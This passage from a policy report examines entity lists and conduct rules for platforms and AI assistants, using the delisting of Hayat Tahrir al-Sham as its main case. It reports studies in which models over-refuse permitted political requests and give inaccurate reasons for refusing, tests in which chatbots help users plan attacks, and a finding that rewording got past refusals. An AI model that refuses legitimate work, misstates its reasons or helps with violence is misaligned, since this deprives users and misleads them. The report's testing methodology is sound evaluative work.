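A platform can also make fewer mistaken removals by removing less, so precision needs to be read alongside the harmful material the platform misses. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish report on platform transparency, cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 percent during 2025. ADL's *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub* attributes a "dramatic increase" in antisemitism and extremism on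 Meta's platforms to the overhaul. ADL campaigns against antisemitism, and its causal claim is hard to test because the war in Gaza and other events also affected what people posted.

Meta, by contrast, reports that the prevalence of violating content stayed about the same in most areas. Meta estimates prevalence, which is how much of what users see breaks the rules, by having samples labelled. This is the closest thing in Meta's reports to a measure of missed harm, but it depends on the labellers. Meta attributed some increases in 2025, including the one for nudity, largely to changes in how it trained its reviewers. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations* explains that the prevalence figures for this policy also leave out organised crime. The figures therefore would not show whether Meta was missing more posts by drug cartels.

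Comparisons over time will soon be harder. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that Meta would move its enforcement against violent conspiracy networks into its policy on violence and incitement. The threat-signal test for posts about antifa will also apply to QAnon, an American conspiracy movement. If the count under the list-based policy then falls, part of the drop will come from moving this enforcement to another policy.

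### A name filter against a conduct classifier

Neither Meta's figures nor the outside reviews show how a list would compare with a conduct rule on the same material. An invented example can show what the answer depends on. Suppose an assistant handles ten million chats. One million mention a listed name, and the other nine million do not. In 1,000 chats in each group, the user wants help with violence.

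A filter that blocks every chat with a listed name catches 1,000 of the 2,000 harmful chats and wrongly blocks 999,000 harmless ones. Suppose the company instead uses a conduct classifier that catches 90 percent of harmful chats (its recall) and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The classifier catches 1,800 harmful chats and wrongly blocks 99,980 of the 9,998,000 harmless ones, about a tenth as many as the filter.

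The classifier's false-alarm rate would have to be much higher, just under 10 percent (999,000 / 9,998,000), for it to block as many harmless chats as the filter does. Even then, it would catch 800 more harmful chats than the filter if its recall stayed the same.

The break-even rate is the share of harmless chats that mention a listed name. One in ten is probably too high for a general assistant, since most people want help with tasks such as emails, code and homework. If one harmless chat in a thousand mentioned a listed name, the break-even rate would be 0.1 percent, and a classifier with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would block ten times as many harmless chats as the filter. The filter would still miss every harmful chat that left out the name. A company can count the mentions in its own logs before choosing between the filter and the classifier, though the count will probably rise if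 it adds aliases such as "Aziz" to the filter.

Under a strict hybrid, the company blocks a chat only if it contains a listed name and the classifier also flags it. This reduces false alarms to 9,990 but catches only 900 harmful chats, because it lets through all nine million chats without a listed name.

A looser hybrid would also check the chats without a listed name. In the example, 1 in 1,000 chats with a listed name is harmful, compared with 1 in 9,000 of the others, so the company has reason to require stronger signs of harm when no name appears. It could keep the original setting for chats with a name and use a more cautious one for the rest, which lowers recall there to 80 percent and the false alarm rate to 0.3 percent. It would then catch 1,700 harmful chats and wrongly block 36,987 harmless ones.

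| Rule (illustrative figures) | Harmful chats caught, of 2,000 | Harmless chats blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block every listed name | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Conduct classifier | 1,800 | 99,980 |
| Strict hybrid | 900 | 9,990 |
| Looser hybrid | 1,700 | 36,987 |

Compared with the classifier alone, the looser hybrid blocks about 63,000 fewer harmless chats and misses 100 more harmful ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm those 100 users could do with the answers. A company might accept that trade-off for propaganda but not for bomb instructions. The hybrid is also more than three times as likely to block a harmless chat if it mentions a listed name. If the list consists mostly of Middle Eastern groups, people who write about the Middle East will bear most of that extra risk.

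All four rules have poor precision because harmful chats are so rare. Even under the strict hybrid, more than nine in ten blocked chats are harmless, and under the classifier alone about 98 in 100 are. A company should therefore not refuse a chat outright just because the classifier flags it. Suppose it sends the 101,780 chats the classifier flags through a slower check, which clears 95 percent of the harmless ones and still flags 95 percent of the harmful ones. It would then block 1,710 harmful chats and 4,999 harmless ones. Real checks would probably do less well, because different models often misclassify the same chats.

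The example also assumes the classifier is equally accurate for everyone, but BSR's findings on Palestinian Arabic give reason to doubt this. Suppose 1 percent of an assistant's harmless chats are in that dialect, and the classifier wrongly blocks 10 percent of them and 1 percent of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate would be 1.09 percent, so a company that looked only at the average would hardly notice the problem.

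## Testing assistants for unequal and missed refusals

An average error rate can hide unequal treatment of organisations, just as it can hide a higher error rate in one dialect. An assistant may answer questions about one militia and refuse the same questions about another, even if its maker has never written an entity list. A company can check for this with a *paired test*, in which it sends the assistant two requests that differ only in the organisation's name and compares the responses.

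Suppose a tester writes 200 harmless questions about the history of an armed group and sends each one twice, once naming group A and once naming group B. The assistant answers both versions of 150 questions and refuses both versions of 20. In the remaining 30 pairs, it refuses only the question about A 24 times and only the question about B 6 times. Its refusal rate is 22 percent for A (44 of 200) and 13 percent for B (26 of 200). If the name made no difference, each group would account for about half of the 30 one-sided refusals, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur by chance about once in 700 tests.

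The questions in a paired test have to deserve the same response for both names. An assistant should help raise money for a hospital but not for Islamic State, so different responses to those requests don't show a fault. A paired test also can't detect an assistant that would help any group plan a massacre, because that assistant treats every name equally. To find *missed refusals*, where an assistant helps with something it should have declined, a tester has to send harmful requests and count how many succeed.

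### Ten models and ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) compares how ten AI models handled the same requests about different governments. The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place it picked four targets: a named leader, an office such as "the King", an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It sent every model seven requests about each target, repeating each request five times, and received 13,524 responses in March 2026.

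| Requests | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A protest flyer; a satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinions: whether the target has done a good job, whether there are good reasons to protest against it, whether to support it | 41% | 41% |
| An argument that violence against the target is justified; a limerick depicting or endorsing violence | 94% | 92% |

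The Board counted evasions as refusals, including "satirical" poems that contained no criticism. Its software's labels matched those of human reviewers on 97 percent of a test sample, so labelling mistakes cannot explain a 20-point gap.

The gap for flyers and limericks varied greatly between models. The Board gives these rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
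|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. It wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. When it refused a flyer about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, it said its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", which its other responses contradict. Gemini 3 Pro usually cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about the Thai and Cambodian kings, although the Board was working from Australia. A user who received only one of these refusals would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

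The refusals do not follow national law closely. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdoğan, even though Turkey enforces the kind of law the Board was studying. Taiwan does not enforce such a law, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 47.5 percent of such requests about authorities in the other four permissive places. A model that had learned to treat the dispute between China and Taiwan as sensitive might respond this way regardless of Taiwan's law.

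The Oversight Board could not determine what caused the gap. The models may have learned caution from their training data, developers may have trained them to avoid controversy, or a company may have deliberately restricted some subjects. The Board suspects that training data explains some of the weaker differences and that later training explains the more consistent ones. A developer could learn much more about its own model by running the same test on copies saved before and after each stage of training.

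The wording of the flyer request also complicates the result. It began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, so the model could reasonably infer that the user was there and might go to prison for the flyer. The Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to speak out against China or Saudi Arabia, but it did not test that case. Still, a model could address the danger by writing the flyer and adding a warning.

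The Board also wrote its prompts only in English and reached the models through cloud services with the extra safety filters switched off, so the chatbots most people use may behave differently. Ten deliberately chosen places are a small sample, however many responses each produced. The Board's funding from Meta is less of a concern, because Meta had no role in the study and its Llama model showed one of the larger gaps.

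Counting refusals misses differences in the answers models give. Overall, the models were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Those answers often appeared to reflect concern for the user, and 57 percent of them mentioned "risk" in the explanation, compared with 12 percent for permissive governments. Both DeepSeek models answered every time that there were no good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities.

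Developers' published positions may explain some of the differences in how often models gave opinions. Claude Opus 4 often declined to give one, while Grok 4 Fast almost never declined. The Board notes that Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, while xAI says it aims to "maximize" users' control. Neither position explains why a model would write a flyer against Trump but refuse to write one against Xi.

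Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused to criticise a government, but they also fulfilled the largest share of requests to write about violence, more than a quarter. GPT-5.2 treated the two sets of governments almost identically and still refused more than 97 percent of the requests about violence, so a developer can apply one rule evenly without loosening another. It is debatable how many of the answers about violence were missed refusals, since some of Gemini's arguments drew on just war theory and the right to revolution, which a political philosophy course might cover.

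### Changing only the place

The Board's targets differed in more than their countries' laws. The House of Lords is a very different institution from the Chinese Communist Party, and models' training data contains far more about some leaders than others. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences by using requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changing only the names of two cities and the government. Each request had versions set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. The requests about tax reform, for example, were set in Suzhou and Chongqing, in Toronto and Vancouver, or in the fictional Pinehill and Lakeside. The researchers sent 216 political requests and 12 unpolitical ones to ten models.

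| Models | Refused, China | Refused, foreign democracy | Refused, invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese developers | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from American developers | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

For the Chinese models, the difference between China and a foreign democracy was about 62 percentage points. The invented places serve as a check, because models reacting to place names in general would have refused requests about Pinehill about as often as requests about Suzhou. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

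The American models showed the same pattern to a smaller degree, which supports the Board's findings in an experiment with a tighter design than the Board's. But every foreign country in the experiment was a democracy, so the results cannot show whether the American models were cautious about China in particular or about authoritarian states in general.

The researchers also varied whether requests asked for help organising other people or for research or writing that the user would do alone. The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of the organising requests and 32.6 percent of the solo ones. Opposing the government raised the refusal rate by a smaller amount, 15 percentage points. Even when the user wanted to organise people in support of the government, the models refused more than half the time. In effect, they applied an unwritten hybrid rule, in which a reference to China and a plan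 to organise people each raised the chance of refusal.

The models did not always act on a distinction they could recognise. In a separate test in Chinese, the researchers asked the four Chinese models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them. The three that never refused this task correctly classified 95 percent of requests for solo political criticism as not organising anyone. Yet in the main experiment, the four models refused 42 percent of solo requests that opposed the government. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that can explain a conduct rule correctly will follow it.

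Liu and colleagues also tried a broader comparison that did not hold the request fixed. They tested whether Chinese models were especially prone to refuse political requests, compared with other harmful requests of similar severity. The estimated difference between Chinese and American models was 18 points, but chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.24), and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models. A difference in overall refusal rates may therefore mostly reflect which models the tester chose, so it is worth holding the request fixed.

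The researchers call two further results preliminary, because AI reviewers had coded the responses and nobody had yet resolved their disagreements. The first is that when they repeated the main experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and foreign democracies was about 42 points smaller, and the models gave evasive or heavily qualified answers 23 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent in English. The second is that rewording got answers to about three-quarters of the requests the Chinese models had first refused in English. Across all the models, those that refused more often were not harder to get around by rewording.

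AI reviewers also coded the main results, but the researchers settled disagreements and checked a sample of 480 responses against human judgements. The design gives strong evidence that mentioning China changed the response, but it cannot show whether Chinese regulation, the training data or a developer's caution caused the change.

### Questions about political figures

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tested models on individual names, as a company with an entity list would need to. They asked 14 models, in up to six languages, to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures. The models refused 3.3 percent of the time. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about people born in China than about others, and two Russian models refused most often about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on,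 refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

The study appeared in April 2025, and developers have since replaced the models it covers, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also did not match politicians from different countries for fame, for what they have done or for how much has been written about them, so its results show that refusals vary with birthplace but not that birthplace causes them. The researchers asked only one question, so a model that refuses to describe a president might still help a user to criticise one.

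The software that judged the responses wrongly counted some of them as refusals. It did this when Gemini pointed out that "Michael Collins" could mean the Irish revolutionary or the American astronaut, and sometimes when a model said it did not know the person. A tester studying obscure militias would often find that models don't know the group, and should record those answers separately from refusals.

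The researchers also looked for omissions. For example, if at least 80 percent of the models attributed a particular crime to a person and another model left it out, the researchers counted the omission as "soft censorship". Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often left out such details. "Soft censorship" is too strong a term, because a short answer omits more than a long one whatever the developer intended. The models also agreed on a crime in only 9 of 57 cases for people born in China. But a test that counted only refusals would miss an assistant that describes an armed group politely and leaves out its attacks on civilians.

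These studies tested requests about governments, leaders and political activity, not designated groups. A company can borrow their methods, but their refusal rates do not predict how an assistant will treat Hezbollah or the PKK. The Reporters Without Borders test used names from an official list, but accounts of it describe no matching requests about unlisted outlets.

### When assistants help with attacks

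CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that in October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism shared results from testing more than 130 models for missed refusals. Each model received hundreds of requests that someone plotting an attack might make, and in some the user began by claiming to be a terrorist. Three in five models failed, either by scoring below 90 out of 100 or by giving even "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject".

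That figure is not a failure rate for ordinary assistants, because the sample included models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. All of those models failed, according to *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its original form and about 3 with its safeguards removed. Meta replied that it tests its models rigorously and that its terms forbid malicious use. The score of 97 supports the claim about testing, but the terms are unlikely to stop someone who has already removed a model's safeguards. Once a developer lets people download a model, a determined user can remove an entity list or a conduct rule from it.

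When one bad answer means failure, the result also depends on the length of the test. Suppose a model wrongly answers one in 300 mass-casualty requests. It has a 63 percent chance of failing a test with 300 such requests, but only about a 10 percent chance of failing one with 30. The strict rule is reasonable when one answer could help to kill many people, but it makes a pass rate hard to interpret without the number of questions, and two models that both fail may differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

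The benchmark began with a smaller pilot, which Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched at the United Nations in July. The pilot tested 27 models and varied the user's stated purpose. The models complied 17 percent of the time when the user admitted wanting to cause harm and 42 percent of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher. This is a serious weakness in a conduct rule that relies on what users say about themselves. In 15 percent of all responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. A tester who searched only for phrases such as "I can't help" would have recorded some of these as refusals.

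Tech Against Terrorism wants independent safety standards and limits on distributing modified models, and it offers to help developers build safeguards. It therefore benefits if the problem looks serious, though that does not make its scores wrong. Kitson reports that the researchers found no evidence of extremist organisations using the modified models, apart from one extremist chatbot. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, said in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

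In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of consumer chatbots in which testers posed as 13-year-olds who wanted to plan violent attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of ten popular chatbots helped, and that Perplexity and Meta AI did so in almost every exchange. Yet a few months later, Meta AI was the only assistant that refused throughout the Reporters Without Borders test of sanctioned Russian outlets. Meta may have changed the assistant between the two tests, but good results on a list of names still do not show that an assistant will recognise a dangerous act.

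### A test plan for a company's own assistant

An assistant could pass Tech Against Terrorism's test by refusing every request and a paired test by refusing none, so a company needs to send both harmless and harmful requests about the same names. It could do this in five steps.

1. *Choose the names.* Take four regions, such as the Middle East, South Asia, Europe and Latin America. For each, pick two listed groups, one unlisted group that resembles them in size, violence and press coverage, and one invented group.
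2. *Write the requests.* Eight could be harmless, such as a short history, a translation of a public statement or a summary of what critics say. Four could be harmful, such as a recruitment post or a fundraising letter. Send the harmful requests without any name as well. Leave weapons to specialists, since the group's name matters least there.
3. *Add languages.* Use English and three languages that people in the chosen regions speak. Native speakers should write the requests and use the names and spellings that local people use.
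4. *Test the finished product.* Keep its filters and search tools switched on, because a name filter or a web page can change the response. Send each request five times, each in a new conversation.
5. *Judge the responses.* Record full help, partial help, deflection, ignorance and refusal separately, and count a warning followed by full help as help. Have two reviewers judge each response, with the group's name hidden where possible.

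With 16 names, 12 requests, four languages and five repetitions, this produces 3,840 responses, not counting the harmful requests without a name. That is enough to find a large difference between regions but not a small one. A tester needs about 70 different requests in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as wide as the Board's (14 versus 34 percent), and about 1,100 for a gap of 2 versus 4 percent. Repeating a request shows how consistent the assistant is, but five copies of one question provide much less evidence of a gap than five different questions.

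Real armed groups differ too much for a tester to match them as precisely as Liu and colleagues matched cities. This matters less for the harmless requests, because refusing one is a mistake whichever group it names. A student should be able to get a history of any of the groups, however violent. Matching helps mainly to explain the mistaken refusals, and the pattern of results can suggest possible causes.

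| Result | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests about listed groups only | A name filter, or a model that has learned the list | The same requests with the filter off |
| Refuses harmless requests about every group from one region | The model or a classifier associates the region with terrorism | The examples used in training |
| Writes recruitment posts for unlisted groups only | The rule works as an entity list, whatever the policy says | The wording of the conduct rule, and whether the model follows it |
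| Refuses a harmful request with a name but fulfils it without one | The assistant reacts to the name more than the act | Other descriptions of the same act |
| Refuses in English but helps or deflects in another language | Weaker training or filters in that language | Separate error rates for each language |
| Answers about every group but omits some groups' attacks | Uneven sources or training | The main facts, against a checklist written beforehand |

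The company should decide what counts as a failure before it runs the test, or it will be tempted to explain away bad results. It could allow a small difference between regions in how often the assistant refuses harmless requests, but count even one recruitment post written for a group that attacks civilians as a failure. It should also keep some of the test requests secret from the people who train the model, who could otherwise train it to handle those requests correctly without correcting how it handles similar ones.

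Tests that use single requests will still miss some failures. A user who is drifting towards violence may never ask for a recruitment post, and an assistant's replies may each seem acceptable but together encourage the user over several weeks. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark for such conversations that the organisation is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation. A company could add paired conversations to its test, in which two invented users express the same grievance and the same growing interest in violence, but one admires a jihadist group and the other a neo-Nazi one. If the assistant challenges only one of them, its conduct rule depends on ideology, even if the company doesn't list any groups by name.

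## Removing names and responding to political change

A company has to repeat tests like these whenever a group on its list changes. An armed movement can make peace, break up or take over a government, and the officials who listed it may need years to agree on removing it from the list (*delisting*). The best-documented recent example is Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that overthrew Syrian president Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

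### Two posts from the last days of the war

HTS grew out of the Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. According to Security Council Report (2025), which follows the Council's work, the UN Security Council listed HTS's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in July 2013 and the Nusra Front in May 2014, and treated HTS as an alias of the Front. The United States had also designated al-Sharaa and HTS, and Meta had both in Tier 1 of its own list.

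HTS began its final offensive on 27 November 2024. The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) describes two Facebook posts that followed. On 28 November, a user who later identified as a journalist posted a video in which a masked HTS commander urged rebels to "attack your enemies and suffocate them" and told Assad's soldiers they could only die, flee or defect. The caption gave the speaker's name and two hashtags. Meta removed the video within 15 minutes, after almost 5,000 views.

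On 7 December, the day before HTS entered Damascus, the administrator of a public page posted a photograph of al-Sharaa with an extract from a speech he had given earlier that day. In it, al-Sharaa congratulated his fighters on freeing prisoners and told them to "not waste a single bullet except in the chests of your enemy". Meta's software detected the post, and Meta removed it within minutes.

Meta gave both users a severe strike, stopped them from livestreaming and reduced the reach of their pages. It rejected both appeals. That month it also removed a comment in Bulgarian that only named HTS as one of the groups that had driven Assad out and linked to its Wikipedia article. The Oversight Board's *Link to Wikipedia Article on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* records that Meta restored the comment once the Board asked about it.

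### An unannounced exception for the new president

Al-Sharaa became interim president at the end of January 2025. Meta's rules then treated anyone who shared one of his official statements without comment as sharing the words of a listed terrorist. On 25 February Meta told its moderators to allow such posts if he had made the statement as president. The guidance was confidential, and the public learned of it only when the Board announced the two cases in May. On 20 May Meta widened the guidance to allow any reference to al-Sharaa, including favourable ones.

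Nobody else in the government had a similar exception, although many senior officials came from HTS. The interior minister, Anas Khattab, was on the UN and American lists. A Syrian who posted a notice from Khattab without comment could still have had the post removed.

Meta could not have delisted al-Sharaa at that point without breaking its own rules. In January 2024 Meta had set three conditions for removing a name:

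- the US government does not designate the entity as a foreign terrorist organisation, a Specially Designated Global Terrorist or a drug kingpin;
- the entity is no longer involved in violence or hate;
- it is not a symbol of violence or hate, and nobody can use it to incite more.

The condition about American lists lets the US government block a group's removal. On 8 July 2025 the United States revoked HTS's designation as a foreign terrorist organisation, and in October Meta was still considering whether to delist the group. But HTS remained a Specially Designated Global Terrorist, so it could not meet the condition however its members behaved.

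The condition about violence is hard to apply to any group that takes over a state, since states use force. In March 2025, government forces and allied fighters killed hundreds of Alawite civilians on Syria's coast. Meta's published conditions give no indication of how Meta would weigh killings by former members of a listed group who now serve in an army.

### Why the Board divided

On 2 October 2025 the Board ordered Meta to restore both posts. It agreed with Meta that the posts broke the ban on channelling, because neither user had indicated a purpose such as news reporting. It also found that they broke Meta's rule against incitement, because both contained clear calls for violence. The incitement rule is a conduct rule, so Meta could have removed both posts even if it had never listed HTS.

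The majority relied instead on Meta's *newsworthiness allowance*, which lets a specialist team leave up a post that breaks the rules if the public interest outweighs the risk. Meta rarely uses it, and granted only 32 allowances in the year to June 2024 and none for Syria in the months before Assad fell. The majority wanted an allowance that also covered other people who had shared the same video and image.

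The majority argued mainly that civilians needed the information. Assad's government controlled the traditional media and arrested people for what they posted, so many Syrians depended on social networks to find out where the fighting was. The video announced a new phase of the war, and the photograph indicated that the rebels were about to enter Damascus. People living under surveillance also had good reason to post without commentary, and their readers could probably tell what they meant. The majority also thought a bystander's repost would not make HTS's fighters, whom the speakers were addressing, any more likely to attack.

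The minority saw the posts as relaying, without comment, orders to kill from powerful commanders of a group with a recent record of serious abuses. It thought the posts contained little to help civilians stay safe, and that Syrians could find more objective updates elsewhere on social media. It also argued that reposts like these would in effect give a banned group a presence on Facebook. The Board had decided in similar circumstances that the Sudanese Rapid Support Forces video should be removed, and the minority considered the differences between the cases minor.

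The majority has the better argument about risk, because HTS's fighters were already under orders and had little need of Facebook to receive them. It also reasonably distinguishes the Sudanese case, in which the video exposed a prisoner and the caption appeared to endorse the threat. The dispute about usefulness is harder to settle because it depends on what else Syrians could see that week, which neither side had measured. SMEX (2025) told the Board that Meta's policies had led the company to remove too much material vital to public understanding of Syria, but SMEX too described a pattern and did not count posts.

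The Board asked Meta to study how the ban on channelling affects civilians in wars. It also asked for a publicly announced crisis measure that could suspend the ban or the penalties for breaking it. In *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025, last updated that December), Meta agreed to restore the posts and assess whether the crisis measure was feasible. It said it would consult outside experts about the policy but did not expect to do formal research, so the Board may never get the evidence it lacked.

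### Calls to fight an army and calls to fight a listed group

One of the users asked why Meta had allowed pictures and quotations of Assad throughout the war but not of al-Sharaa. The Board found a similar imbalance in the rules on violence. Meta allowed some calls for violence against listed groups but prohibited them against regular armies, whatever either side had done. A supporter of Assad could post that they hoped the army would wipe out HTS, but a supporter of HTS could not post the same about the army.

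UN investigators had found that HTS members tortured and unlawfully killed civilians. They had also found continuing patterns of crimes against humanity by Assad's government, whose forces and allies killed the vast majority of the war's victims. Yet Meta defines a terrorist organisation as a "non-state actor", so Assad's army could not have qualified regardless of how many people it killed.

Some of this is defensible. Governments may lawfully use force, and a platform that listed armies would end up banning many defence ministries, so there is reason to let armies have accounts. Users should also be able to say they want Islamic State defeated. But neither point explains why one side's supporters may call for killing when the other side's may not. In March 2022, Meta temporarily relaxed the rule to let users in Ukraine and some nearby countries call for violence against invading Russian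 soldiers.

A rule limited to deliberate violence against civilians would remove most of the imbalance. The two Syrian posts might have stayed up under it, because both speeches were about fighting Assad's forces, although the minority believed that the "enemies" at risk included civilians. An AI company can apply the same rule to recruitment. An assistant that refused to write a recruitment speech for HTS in 2024 because the group had killed civilians should also have refused to write one for Assad's army. The company can easily check this with a paired test that names a state in one of the two prompts.

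### How long the official lists took

Governments removed HTS and its leaders from their lists in stages. Global Issues' *Security Council lifts terror-related sanctions on Syrian President* (2025) reports that Britain delisted HTS in October 2025. In November the Security Council removed al-Sharaa and Khattab by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining, and the United States and Britain removed them from their own lists the next day, according to Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Delisting requests normally go to the Council's sanctions committee, but the United States put this one to the full Council.

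The committee delisted HTS itself in February 2026 (UN Security Council, 2026). The new Syrian authorities had requested the delisting, according to Arab News' *In major policy shift on Syria, UN Security Council lifts sanctions*. The last American terrorist designation ended in August, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US removes Syria from state sponsors of terrorism list* reports.

| Date | Change | Time since Assad fell |
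|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | United States ends HTS's designation as a foreign terrorist organisation | 7 months |
| October 2025 | Britain delists HTS | 10 months |
| 6–7 November 2025 | UN, then the United States and Britain, delist al-Sharaa and Khattab | 11 months |
| 27 February 2026 | UN delists HTS | Almost 15 months |
| 24 August 2026 | United States ends HTS's remaining terrorist designation | More than 20 months |

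The UN's entry for HTS was out of date well before the war ended. In a copy published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the entry still described the group as aligned with al-Qaeda and carrying out terrorist operations. The latest event it described was from January 2017, and the last review had ended in November 2021. Al-Sharaa had announced a break with al-Qaeda in 2016. The UN had reason to doubt him then, but a company relying on the entry in 2025 would have been using an assessment several years old.

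Since August 2026, HTS has met Meta's condition about American lists. Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, updated on 1 October, repeats the three conditions and confirms that the list is still confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether HTS is on it. Meta is, however, dealing with the new government. Attal (2026) reports for Syria's state news agency, in *Syrian Information Minister, Meta regional director discusses digital media cooperation*, that Meta's regional director met the information minister in Damascus on 13 October. Two days earlier, another minister had discussed the return of Meta's advertising and business services.

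### The Taliban and the Houthis

In Syria, the official lists eventually changed to reflect events. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, but the United States kept the terrorist designation it had imposed in 2002, and Meta kept its ban. Meta made short-lived exceptions that autumn, but in January 2022 it still removed the Indian newspaper's report on girls' schools. The Oversight Board (2022) found that Meta put the post in a queue for correcting mistakes, where nobody reviewed it. Meta replaced its general ban on praise in December 2023, 28 months after the takeover. Its exception for al-Sharaa came much sooner, 11 weeks after Assad's fall, but covered only him.

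The United States has repeatedly changed the official status of the Houthis, who have held Yemen's capital since 2014. It designated them as terrorists on 19 January 2021 and withdrew the designation on 16 February. It designated them as global terrorists again in February 2024, after their attacks on shipping in the Red Sea, and as a foreign terrorist organisation in March 2025. Outsiders cannot measure how quickly Meta responded to each change. A company that reviewed its list every three months could have missed the 2021 designation.

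American officials withdrew the Houthis' designation in 2021 because they feared it would block food and aid to Yemen, not because they judged that the group had become peaceful. A company that copied the change would have relaxed its rules on Houthi propaganda in response to a decision made to protect aid deliveries.

The US Treasury can use licences to treat a listed group differently from the country it runs. In February 2022 it licensed transactions with Afghanistan's governing institutions, and on 6 January 2025, within a month of Assad's fall, it did the same for Syria's. The groups' names stayed on the list. A company that copies the names but overlooks the licences will therefore restrict more than the sanctions do.

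### Three clocks in an assistant

An assistant's answer about a listed group can reflect three dates: when officials last changed their list, when the company last changed its policy, and when the model's training data ends. On 1 March 2026, HTS was no longer on the UN list, the British list or one American list, but it was still on another American list. An American company could not lawfully have treated HTS as an ordinary customer, but it could decide for itself whether its assistant should help a Syrian student write a favourable essay about the group. An answer based on training data that ended in mid-2025 would have wrongly stated that the UN still listed HTS.

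Errors caused by the training date are the hardest to notice. A model trained on data up to 2023 may identify al-Sharaa mainly as Abu Mohammed al-Jawlani, the name he used as a militant, and may refuse to draft a diplomat's letter congratulating him on his presidency. The same model could give the outdated answer that the United States had removed the Houthis from its terrorist lists, although it relisted them in February 2024. Newer data only partly solves the problem, because the training data for a model built soon after Assad's fall would include years of reports about HTS as a terrorist group and only weeks of reports about it in government.

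The official lists should control accounts and payments where the law requires it, and the company's policy should control refusals. Neither should depend on when the model's training data ends, so the company needs to give the model a group's current entry, with its dates, whenever the answer to a request depends on that group's status. A model without access to current information should tell the user when its training data ends.

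### A maintenance procedure

A company that keeps a list for recruitment and funding requests could maintain it as follows. The time limits are suggestions, and a small company might need longer ones.

1. *Name the person who decides.* One senior employee, with a deputy, is responsible for every addition, suspension and removal. A second person approves each change, so that nobody can rewrite the list alone, as an xAI employee reportedly did with Grok's instructions.
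2. *Check official lists every day.* The UN emails governments and private organisations after each change, and it publishes the list in a format that software can read. Mr. Sanctions' *UNSC removes 3 from ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida sanctions* (2026) reproduces one such notice, covering three removals and three amendments within three days in October. The legal team updates account checks the same day. The decision-maker then has two weeks to decide whether the assistant's answers should change too.
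3. *Give every voluntary entry an expiry date.* An entry lapses after a year, or after six months if the group governs territory, unless the decision-maker renews it on recent evidence. A ceasefire, a split, a change of name or the capture of a capital triggers a review at once.
4. *Provide for an emergency suspension.* The decision-maker can suspend an entry within 48 hours for up to 30 days. The conduct rule and the legal checks on accounts stay in force.
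5. *Update the whole product.* Engineers delete the group's aliases from filters, correct the entries that software adds to prompts, and check the examples that train classifiers. The UN listed HTS under several names, including "Assembly for the Liberation of Syria", and one forgotten alias could keep an old restriction in place. The company then repeats its paired tests.
6. *Keep a public change record.* Each line gives the date, the name, the old and new status, the reason and the job title of the person who decided. The company also records emergency suspensions there on the day they begin.

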